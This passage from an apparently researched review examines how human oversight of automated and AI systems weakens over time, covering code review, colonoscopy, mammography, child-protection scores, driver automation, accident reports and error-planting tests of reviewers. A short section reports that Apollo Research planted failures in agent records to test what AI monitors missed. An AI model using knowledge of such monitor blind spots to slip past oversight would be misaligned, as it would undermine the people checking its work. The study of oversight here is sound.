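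Justified trust could account for much of the rise in approvals on GitHub. The agents were receiving updates, their users were learning what to ask for, and reviewers' comments stayed as specific as ever. The company's steady revert rate fits this explanation, but it would also be expected if human review had never prevented many reverts. Khojah and colleagues cite research in which only about 15% of the changes prompted by code review affected how a program worked, while most of the others improved its structure or documentation. A team could cut back on reviewing structure and documentation for a long time before it had to revert more changes.

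The case for complacency is the weakest of the three, mainly because it depends on the real error rate and how much harm a missed error does, and none of these studies measured either. The most plausible examples are the projects that merged every agent-written change unread in mid-2025, but many of them stopped doing so within a year, while agents were getting better. If growing trust in AI mainly determined whether people review its code, the share of unreviewed changes should have gone up.

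A company could find out more by taking random samples of the changes its reviewers approved early and late in the period, and asking experts to look for serious faults without telling them which sample each change came from. If 5% of the early changes had a serious fault, the experts would need to examine about 430 changes from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10%. This would take a lot of expert time, but it would directly measure how often faults got past review. To learn whether reviewers had also become worse at catching faults, the company would need the changes as they were first submitted, including those that reviewers sent back.

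## Records from clinics, public offices and vehicles

Code-review records rarely show which changes contained errors. In medicine, child protection and transport, someone sometimes finds out whether the machine was wrong, because a biopsy shows whether a spot was cancer, a social worker visits the family, or a ship runs aground. The people in these records were also doing their ordinary work, often for months, and their mistakes could hurt someone.

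These records are realistic, but they give researchers less control than an experiment would. When a hospital brings in a new program, its patients or staffing may change at the same time, and staff often choose when to use the program. Researchers are also more likely to learn the correct answer in some cases than in others. If the software and the radiologists all clear a mammogram, nobody does a biopsy, so a cancer they all missed isn't counted unless it is found later. Field records are therefore a better measure of how often people overrule a machine than of how many of its errors they miss.

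### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI program can mark suspected growths on the screen, and the doctor is supposed to keep looking for any it misses. If she gets worse at searching after months with the program, she also gets worse at reviewing its work.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for a decline in doctors' skill at four Polish centres that introduced a detection program in late 2021. From then on, the program was on or off depending on the date. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the program arrived and the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

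| | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the program arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, program off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, program on | 734 | 25.3% |

The drop from 28.4% to 22.4% is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who become accustomed to AI assistance are less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

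However, these percentages are the share of patients in whom a doctor found an adenoma, so they also fall if fewer patients have one. Patients' age and sex do not explain the drop, but other things about them may have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI program was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, and the later patients may have differed from the earlier ones. The doctors' workload may have grown by less than this, because the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, some of which presumably filled slots that screening had left empty. Sánchez suggests seasonal variation as another possible cause of the drop.

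The last row of the table shows that the Polish doctors found adenomas in fewer patients with the program than they had before it arrived. This complicates the case for blaming the AI, because Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which such programs raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by about eight percentage points. Either the doctors' own searching had declined enough to cancel out the program's help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation and conclude that AI may have looked good in the trials partly because it had made doctors worse at working without it. The second explanation is simpler, and the study cannot rule it out.

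The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest drops, which may be because those rates were high partly by luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change, so if doctors began to miss growths, most of those were probably less dangerous ones.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline after doctors stopped using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors work without AI, then with it, then without it again, across 5,013 colonoscopies. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. For the seven inexperienced doctors, the figure rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but almost all of that rise disappeared after adjusting for which doctor did each colonoscopy.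 The three inexperienced doctors with the lowest initial rates did few colonoscopies in the final phase.

Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If the Polish decline was real, it may have come from a habit that wears off rather than a lasting loss of skill. That would matter for Bauer's estimates of skill loss, which drew partly on the Polish study. But the experienced Norwegians had found no more polyps with the program than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced ones had up to two years of extra practice by the final phase, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

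### Overruling the software in breast screening

In German breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites where radiologists could choose, case by case, whether to use an AI program. The program tags the least suspicious mammograms "normal" before anyone reads them. It also shows an alert if a radiologist clears a mammogram that the program rates highly suspicious.

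Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and rejected 52%. The alerts they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 11 alerts shown. Most alerts were probably false alarms, so rejecting half of them does not seem stubborn. The number of rejected alerts that pointed to a real cancer is unknown.

The "normal" tags are a better test of deference, because the program rated every mammogram but showed its ratings only to radiologists who were using it. The published totals allow a comparison of mammograms with the same tag, visible or hidden:

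| Mammograms tagged "normal" | Tag visible to at least one radiologist | Tag hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to the conference anyway | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Women recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Biopsies per 10,000 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Radiologists who could see the tag questioned these mammograms as often as those who could not, but they found cancer only a little over half as often. They found 20 cancers, and would have found about 36 at the other group's rate.

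The tag may have led radiologists to dismiss some real cancers, but the difference in cancers is on the edge of what chance could produce. Selection could also explain it, because radiologists used the program more often for mammograms tagged "normal" and may have picked the easiest ones. Even if the tag caused the whole shortfall, the 16 missed cancers are far fewer than the 204 diagnosed after radiologists accepted an alert, although the second radiologist might have caught some of those 204 anyway. After adjustment for differences between the groups, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.7 without it.

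Radiologists using the program spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on those with no tag or alert. Eisemann and colleagues could not time radiologists who worked without the program, so it is unclear whether the tag made radiologists read faster or the tagged mammograms were easier to read.

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, shows how radiologists treat cases that only an AI program flags. Two radiologists and the program each read the mammograms, and any of the three could send a case to a panel. The first results raised concern that radiologists agreed with the program too readily when it was wrong and too rarely when it was right. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes a later analysis that compared the panels' decisions by who had flagged the case. Panels recalled 4.6% of the women whom only the AI had flagged and 14.2%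 of those whom only one radiologist had flagged. Among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged by the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by the radiologist.

Every 1,000 flags from the AI led to 46 recalls and about 10 detected cancers, while every 1,000 from a lone radiologist led to 142 recalls and about 5 detected cancers. The panels seem to have demanded stronger evidence from the AI than from a colleague. Whether they demanded too much depends on how many of the women they did not recall had cancer.

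*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), a smaller German study, also used AI as a third reader. Subtracting the study's totals for two readers from those for three leaves 861 cases that only the AI had flagged. The conference recalled 149 of these women, or 17%, and 10 had cancer. That is about 12 cancers per 1,000 flags, hardly more than in Sweden, although the German conference recalled almost four times as large a share of the flagged women. The Swedish panels may therefore have missed few cancers by being strict, though the two studies used different software and screened different women.

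Lehnen's radiologists did their first reading without seeing the AI's results and found 13 cancers that the AI had not flagged. In Chen's experiment, readers could see the software's marks and caught fewer than half of the cancers it had missed. Lehnen's 13 catches don't give a comparable rate, because a cancer that both the radiologists and the AI missed would not appear in the study.

### Child-protection workers and wrong risk scores

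Some of the clearest field evidence that overseers don't always defer is a decade old and involves a much simpler system. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool that uses public records to rate each family's risk from 1 to 20. For some of the highest-risk cases it also displayed a "mandatory" flag, which workers could overrule only with a supervisor's approval.

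The county later discovered that a fault had fed wrong data into some of the scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020). Workers overruled the flag, choosing not to investigate, in 34% of all flagged cases and in 43% of those flagged only because of the fault.

They did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Their suspicions were often justified. When investigators followed up the cases that had scored too low, they offered services to more than half of the families, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

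The workers did take the tool into account. After it was introduced, they investigated 71% of the cases that deserved the flag, up from 58% before. They could have disagreed with wrong scores without realizing the scores were wrong. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, and someone who relies mainly on such evidence will disagree with wrong scores more often than with right ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that these workers had learned to make the decision before the tool existed. People hired later might not do as well.

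In this study, "wrong" means only that the score differed from what the model would have produced with the correct data. The difference was usually small, and the model could be mistaken about a family even when its data were correct.

More recent evidence suggests that a score's influence can fade over time. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023 from a large county in the western United States. For technical reasons, teams that met in the morning could see a risk score and teams that met in the afternoon could not. Access to the score made teams less likely to investigate low-risk reports but did not change how they handled higher-risk ones. The effect was strongest in the first months and then weakened.

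The effect weakened, whereas it should have grown if familiarity always led to deference. Teams may have stopped paying attention to the score. Or people who worked in both sessions may have learned from the morning scores which reports were low-risk and used that knowledge in the afternoon, which would have closed the gap even though the tool still influenced them.

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm put too much weight on a family's history. That can be a good reason to overrule a score, but a caseworker could raise the same objection to almost any score she disliked. Overruling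 the tool also has drawbacks. Haim and Vaithianathan cite a randomised trial in a similar setting in which introducing a risk tool reduced the number of child injuries that hospitals reported.

### Drivers over a month

Studies of drivers can follow the same person for weeks while the car's automation stays the same. Reagan and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, observed ten volunteers who drove a Volvo with two kinds of assistance. Adaptive cruise control manages the car's speed and its distance from the car ahead. Pilot Assist also keeps the car in the centre of its lane. The driver has to supervise both. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged when instruments in the car recorded them handling a phone or other electronics, or taking both hands off the wheel.

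At first, drivers were disengaged about equally often with and without Pilot Assist, a partial automation system. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to be disengaged when using it as they had been at the start, according to *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, a summary by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the American research body behind the trial. Hagerty's *study highlights the dangers of partially autonomous cars* reports that they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist as when driving manually.

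Improvements in the system cannot explain this change. The drivers may have become less attentive through repetition, or they may have concluded from a month of safe driving that the system needed less watching. The comparison with manual driving is less reliable, because drivers choose when to switch the automation on and may do so mostly on easy roads.

*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* repeated the analysis with 29 drivers in three groups. In all three, using Pilot Assist was associated with more distraction. In one group, distraction did not increase over the month, but only because it was high from the beginning. Those drivers were distracted more than 30% of the time they used Pilot Assist, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. The groups had different versions of the software,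 but the researchers could not say whether this explained the differences between them.

The same IIHS release describes a study of 14 people who used Tesla's Autopilot for a month, having never used partial automation before. CarSifu's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* reports that the participants triggered 3,858 warnings, which the car gives when a driver seems inattentive, in about 19,300 kilometres, or one every five kilometres. They usually nudged the steering wheel within about three seconds, which was normally enough to prevent a stronger warning. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that drivers had adapted their behaviour so that they could do other things. A prompt response to an attention check therefore doesn't show that the driver was watching the road.

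None of these studies measured how often drivers caught the automation's mistakes. A driver who looks away more often might still look back often enough to catch them on an empty road. But the margin for error is small, because a car travelling at 110 kilometres an hour covers about 60 metres in two seconds.

### A grounded ship and a death in Tempe

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board when it ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the accident in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

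Soon after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS receiver began to estimate the ship's position from its speed and heading, a method that ignores drift from wind and current. It sounded a brief alarm and showed the change in small letters on its display. The autopilot treated the estimates as real satellite positions and steered by them for about 34 hours.

The officers regularly plotted the ship's position on a chart, but they took the position from the same GPS receiver as the autopilot, so their plots agreed with it. Checking either the depth of the water or a separate radio-navigation receiver, which was working on the bridge, would have exposed the error. On the last evening, the chief officer mistook the radar echo of a different buoy for that of the one he expected. The second officer never saw the next buoy on the route but told the captain that he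 had. Lookouts reported lights, and later discoloured water, that did not fit the planned course.

The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automated system, the company's failure to train them properly to use it, and the system's poor design. It also blamed the second officer for not acting on signs that the ship was off course.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed, but was hardly checking it. The NTSB found in its 2019 report that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and did not correctly predict her path. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during self-driving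 and relied on the operator to intervene.

The operator only had to watch the road ahead, but she spent about a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and also faulted Uber for assessing the risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about complacency. Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and managers rarely watched the video recordings that would have shown what operators were doing.

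The operator was in the prototype car because it made mistakes, yet she was not watching the road. People can therefore stop watching a machine long before it becomes reliable. Making the operator look at the road might have saved Herzberg. The Royal Majesty's officers were already checking their position, and checking more often would not have helped unless they had used a different instrument.

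Accidents like these show how oversight can fail, but not how often it does. Investigators start with an error that got through, and they don't investigate when an officer compares two receivers and corrects the course. Ten groundings in a year could result from ten GPS failures that no crew noticed, or from 10,000 failures of which crews caught 99.9%. Similarly, a fall in groundings could come from better receivers or better crews. To estimate a detection rate, a shipping company would have to log every GPS failure, including the harmless ones, and record whether the crew noticed it in time.

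## What reviewers say about their own checking

Records of reviews and accidents can show that someone failed to check a machine, but they seldom show whether she decided not to. The difference matters because a reviewer who knowingly skips low-stakes work can start checking again when the stakes rise, while one who hasn't noticed she has stopped has no reason to. Interviews and surveys can help tell these cases apart, as far as people know what they do and are willing to say so.

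### Deliberate and unnoticed lapses

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed eight students and four working professionals who regularly used generative AI. They asked each person to recall times they had accepted an AI's output without carefully evaluating it, what had led them to do so, and whether they had noticed at the time.

Many of the answers fit the economic models of checking. People said they checked less when little was at stake, when they were short of time or uninterested in the task, and when they were confident in the AI. One described examining a system's work at first and then relaxing: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some knew they were checking less, and one called it a problem of discipline, not of awareness.

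Other participants realized only afterwards, if at all, that they had stopped checking. One said they might not notice the lapse when very busy. Another carried on until the AI cited an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it". A participant could also skip checks on purpose in one situation and by accident in another.

Participants also said they could keep busy with an AI without thinking about its work. One described long exchanges of replies like "this did not work, fix this". Each such reply counts as a challenge, like many of the objections in Baumann's coding logs.

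Twelve interviews cannot show how common each reason is. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, give a better idea. They surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week, and asked each for three examples. Respondents said they had thought critically in 59% of the 936 usable examples. In their own words, they gave these reasons for not doing so, or for finding it difficult:

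| Reason | People who gave it |
|---|---|
| They trusted or relied on the AI for the task | 83 |
| They could not get a better answer out of the AI | 72 |
| They could not judge the answer, often for lack of knowledge | 58 |
| The task was trivial | 55 |
| They had no time | 44 |
| The AI's output was secondary to their goal | 14 |
| Checking was not part of their job | 11 |

The 58 people who could not judge the answer matter most for oversight, because higher stakes alone would not enable them to find an error. Some of the other reasons depend more on the workplace than on the AI. For example, a sales representative had a daily quota to meet, and someone who wrote marketing campaigns left the checking to another part of the team.

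### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

Lee and colleagues also asked respondents to rate, on a five-point scale, how confident they were that the AI could do each task. For each extra point, the odds that they reported thinking critically were half as high. A 60% chance of reporting it, for example, would fall to 43% with one more point of confidence in the AI. The odds were higher when respondents were more confident in themselves, by about 30% for each extra point of confidence in doing the task without AI and about 36% for each extra point of confidence in evaluating the AI's answer.

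General trust in AI made no detectable difference once the analysis included these ratings. People may have been responding to what they thought the AI could do on a particular task rather than to its overall reputation, or the task ratings may have absorbed the effect of general trust.

Lee and colleagues say that their analysis does not establish causation. Confidence in the AI could make people check less, but people who check less would also find fewer faults, which could keep them confident. Respondents rated their confidence after the events they described, so someone who had checked a reference and discovered that the AI invented it would probably have reported less confidence. Easy tasks could also make people confident in the AI while giving them less to think about. The analysis controlled for the broad type of task, such as creating something or seeking advice, but not for its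 difficulty.

The link with self-confidence is just as hard to interpret. People who know a subject well may see more to question in an AI's answer, or thinking hard about the answer may make people feel more capable. The speed-dating experiments show that a good record can cause people to follow a model more often, but they did not measure how carefully anyone checked its predictions.

Respondents also counted setting goals and rewording their instructions to the AI as critical thinking, so a "yes" doesn't mean they verified the answer. Some confused using less effort overall with thinking less critically.

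### What programmers think makes a review shallow

Agarwal and colleagues, who counted unreviewed changes on GitHub, also built a theory of what makes reviews more or less thorough. They collected articles, blog posts and Reddit threads about code review, and had a language model label relevant passages in a random sample of 3,100 documents from 2025 and 2026. They then worked out, largely by hand, how the causes practitioners described fit together. The theory has 26 factors and 67 links between them. Many of the links run through review depth, meaning how much attention the reviewer gives a change.

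| Factor | What practitioners say it does |
|---|---|
| More code to review | Makes reviews shallower, because people skim and lose motivation |
| Code that looks polished | Makes reviews shallower, because clean code seems safe |
| Scepticism about AI | Makes reviews deeper but slower |
| Rules that demand careful review | Make reviews deeper but slower |
| No record of why the code is written as it is | Makes errors harder to catch even with full attention |

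Better coding agents would probably produce more code and more polished code, and on this theory both would make reviews shallower. Practitioners also say that inconsistent output keeps them suspicious. A more consistent agent would give them fewer reminders to be suspicious, even if it still made serious mistakes.

The theory also includes a vicious circle, in which a reviewer who skims a change does not learn how it works, so she reviews later changes to the same project less well. This could happen even to a reviewer who has kept her general skill, because she no longer understands the code around the change.

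Agarwal and colleagues mark three links as contested. Two concern whether automated review improves the quality and security of code. Some practitioners report that AI reviewers catch most planted bugs, while others say the tools catch style problems but miss serious faults and create false confidence. The third is whether review rules slow a team down. Requiring human approval only for risky changes may speed up the rest, but requiring it for every change adds delay.

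The researchers present all this as a theory for others to test. Their sources over-represent vocal early adopters and companies with something to sell, and AI may have written some of the text. A claim may also appear in hundreds of posts because the writers read one another. The link between workload and shallow review has the best independent support, from the company records that He and colleagues studied.

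### Higher standards for AI-written code

If reviewers were simply becoming complacent about AI, we might expect them to say that they trust its code. Most say the opposite. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 software practitioners matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, report further answers from what appears to be the same survey, so the second paper does not independently confirm the first. The last row of this table comes from the second paper:

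| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block a change while part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Likely to accept restructured code that passes its tests, without further explanation | 52.3% | 19.7% |

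The gap in the last row may be overstated. The question about AI-written code always came second, which encourages respondents to contrast the two kinds of code, and it asked about additional *human* explanation. Respondents also named about as many ways of verifying complicated logic in AI-written changes as in human-written ones (2.9 on average, against 3.0), but they relied less on asking for clarification and more on running or inspecting tests.

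Respondents who had reviewed many AI-written pull requests distrusted them almost as much as those who had reviewed few. This is only weak evidence against habituation, because each person answered once and people who disliked AI-written code may have avoided reviewing it. The survey also compares AI with human authors and does not measure change over time. A reviewer could be stricter with AI-written code than with a colleague's and still be more lenient with it than she used to be, so these answers do not contradict the rising approval rates that Yu and colleagues found.

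The effect of an AI label on reviewers is less clear. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept small code revisions. Labelling the revisions as human-written or AI-written had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Khojah's participants, however, looked longer at code labelled as AI-written.

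Reviewers may want to be strict but lack the time. Only 7% of the 203 developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) said they reviewed pull requests with a lot of AI-generated code in roughly the same way as other pull requests. But 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with AI-generated code.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publication for software managers. In the survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Yet 58% said they understood what the code was meant to do but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests, so "manual review" evidently covers several levels of care. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code review tool, sponsored the survey and benefits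 if managers believe that people cannot keep up. This is a reason to be cautious about the finding that 45% consider review capacity their main bottleneck, but it does not obviously explain why 82% reported that manual review continues.

### Confidence after a missed error

Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment that compared what people said about their checking with what they did. Thirty-six people, mostly with intermediate Python skills, each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had a defect that made the supplied tests fail in another two. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which passed those tests. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

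Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were hardly more confident when they had succeeded. The published counts show what happened in the 43 failures:

| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
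| Made a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Checked for a specific problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In 37 of these cases, the participant had made at least one check beyond the required tests and could truthfully have said so in a survey. Most of these participants did check the code, but not the part that contained the error. For example, one task was to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would.

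People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Of the sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other, ten rated themselves more thorough on the task where they caught it, and only one rated themselves less thorough. But finding a defect may itself make people feel thorough. Participants who generally rated themselves high did not spend more time or run more checks than those who rated themselves low, which is a reason to distrust surveys that compare how careful different people say they are.

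After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They then fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. One participant reported checking more thoroughly because of the results. The logs show that participants made extra checks about as often as before (on 91% of these tasks, compared with 92%), but targeted them better and interpreted what they found more accurately. Their average confidence barely changed.

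The interviewees said that an obvious failure made them pay attention again. The experiment supports this only weakly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the effect wears off quickly. But participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure, so if the effect had just worn off, we would expect them to have fixed about four of the 11. Those 11 results came from only six people, and something other than fading attention may explain them.

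The tasks were short and had no real consequences, and one participant admitted to making less effort for that reason. People may catch more errors at work, but they also find out less often about those they miss, so their memories are a poor guide to how many they missed. If one reviewer misses 20 errors in a year and hears about one, while another misses five and hears about two, the second would report more lapses despite missing a quarter as many errors. If a system's remaining errors become subtler, people may also report fewer lapses because fewer of their mistakes come to light. Employers could correct some of these impressions with records, but only 22% of respondents in LeadDev's survey said their organisations track defects that get past review and into use.

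## Keeping reviewers attentive

An employer that doesn't know which errors got past its reviewers can insert some errors of its own and count how many they catch. Airports do this with a technique called *threat image projection*. The X-ray machine occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a bag. A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button. If the object was fictional, a message appears saying so, and she inspects the bag again without it. Otherwise, colleagues search the bag. A screener who misses a fictional object also gets a message, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*. According to Schwaninger and Wales, the psychologist Donald Broadbent was already discussing the basic principle in 1964, in connection with radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

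The technique measures how well each screener detects threats. It also makes threats less rare, which should help because people tend to miss rare targets.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested the measurement with four years of records from a European airport. The machines planted fictional objects in 2.9% of bags, and 728 screeners responded to about 1.2 million of them. Because some planted images are much easier than others, a score based on only a few depends largely on luck. Each screener had to see about 100 images before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences in ability. Reaching 90% took an average of 481 images, and the average screener saw 345 in half a year. The scores' reliability matters to screeners because EU rules require extra training for those who score too low.

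The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of catching these items. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, while their average score on planted images rose over the four years to about 90%. They may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognize the images, because the airport was replacing as few as 10% of them a year.

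Planted images can also look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic because the object seemed to pass through something solid, lay at an odd angle, or was somewhere no terrorist would have put it. They judged only 8% unrealistic when the object was projected into a bag, but 65% when it was projected onto loose items in a tray. A screener who learns to spot such flaws will score well without getting better at finding bombs.

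It is less clear whether planting images makes screeners more vigilant, because neither study compared screeners who see planted images with screeners who never do. The best support is still the laboratory search for a letter T, in which extra targets reduced misses, mainly of targets like the extra ones. Maguire and Dunn drew up a plan to test planted images on American screeners who judged the alarms of an automatic explosives detector. That job is close to reviewing an AI, but the plan reports no results.

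### Planting errors in AI review

Suppose a company plants 50 errors among the outputs its reviewers check in a month, and they catch 30. The estimated detection rate, d, is 60%. A standard formula for the 95% interval around a proportion, with n planted errors and z = 1.96, is

(d + z²/2n ± z√(d(1 − d)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

which gives 46% to 72%. This is precise enough to show that reviewers miss a lot, but not to reveal a modest decline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40%, the company would need to plant about 97 errors in each of the two periods.

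The company can also use the result to estimate how many real errors reviewers missed. If they caught 12 real errors in the same month, and 12 is 60% of the total, there were about 20 real errors and they missed 8. The ends of the interval give 5 and 14 missed errors, but the true range is wider because the 12 is also partly luck. Nobody has to find the missed errors to make this estimate. Without planted errors, experts would have to re-examine about 5,000 outputs to find 50 errors if the system errs 1% of the time.

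The estimate depends on reviewers catching planted and real errors at the same rate. If they catch 60% of the planted errors but only 30% of the real ones, the 12 real errors they caught were out of 40, and they missed 28 rather than the estimated 8. The test would then make the company overconfident, though it was designed to prevent that. The company could reduce this risk by planting real errors that earlier reviewers missed, and by checking whether experienced reviewers can tell real errors from invented ones. It would also have to keep updating its collection of planted errors, because a new version of the system may make different mistakes.

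At the airport's rate of 2.9%, planting 50 errors requires about 1,700 outputs. If each review lasts ten minutes, reviewers spend about eight hours a month on outputs with planted errors. The company also has to remove every planted error afterwards, including those that reviewers approved. This is easy at an airport, where the machine alters only a picture of the bag, but a planted bug left in a program could do real damage.

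Companies have begun to test AI reviewers in this way. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the testing organisation Apollo Research planted failures in records of real agents' work to see what Anthropic's auto mode and a similar OpenAI tool would miss. Nobody had published a comparable test of the people who review what such monitors pass on. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) describes a similar gap for analysts who work with public information, calling human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" part of responsible AI in that field.

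### Making people think before they see the advice

Another approach is to make reviewers form their own view before they can accept the AI's. Psychologists call such devices *cognitive forcing functions*. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three of them in an experiment with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation and sometimes a confidence score. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, click to see it, or first give their own answer, which they could then revise.

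| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forced to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals where the AI was right (calculated from the other rows) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

People followed the AI's wrong suggestions 48% of the time when the system forced them to think, compared with 64% when it did not. None of the three methods of forcing thought clearly beat the others, so the experiment does not show that answering before seeing the AI's suggestion works better than a 30-second delay. People who said they enjoy demanding thinking seemed to benefit most. Participants also trusted the AI less and liked the system less when it forced them to think.

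The bottom row is relevant to the objection that people who have to challenge an AI will also reject it when it is right. Microsoft (2024), a review of about 50 papers, lists poor joint performance and users abandoning the product among the harms of relying on AI too little. Out of 100 decisions in the meal experiment, forcing people to think added about five correct ones where the AI was wrong and lost about four where it was right, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

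This trade-off gets worse as the AI improves. If people behaved the same way with a better system, forcing them to think would lower overall accuracy once the AI erred less than about 21% of the time. With an AI that errs 2% of the time, forcing people to think would be worthwhile only if catching an error mattered about 13 times as much as keeping a correct answer. That may well be true of a missed cancer but not of a typing error. These figures are rough, because they come from rounded averages and the apparent loss on correct advice could be chance. Even so, this approach is probably best reserved for decisions where a missed error would do serious harm.

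Having reviewers write their own answer before seeing the AI's may be impractical for long outputs, because a reviewer who had to produce her own version would lose most of the benefit of having the AI. A less demanding option is to ask her questions about the AI's plan.

### Questions about an AI's plan

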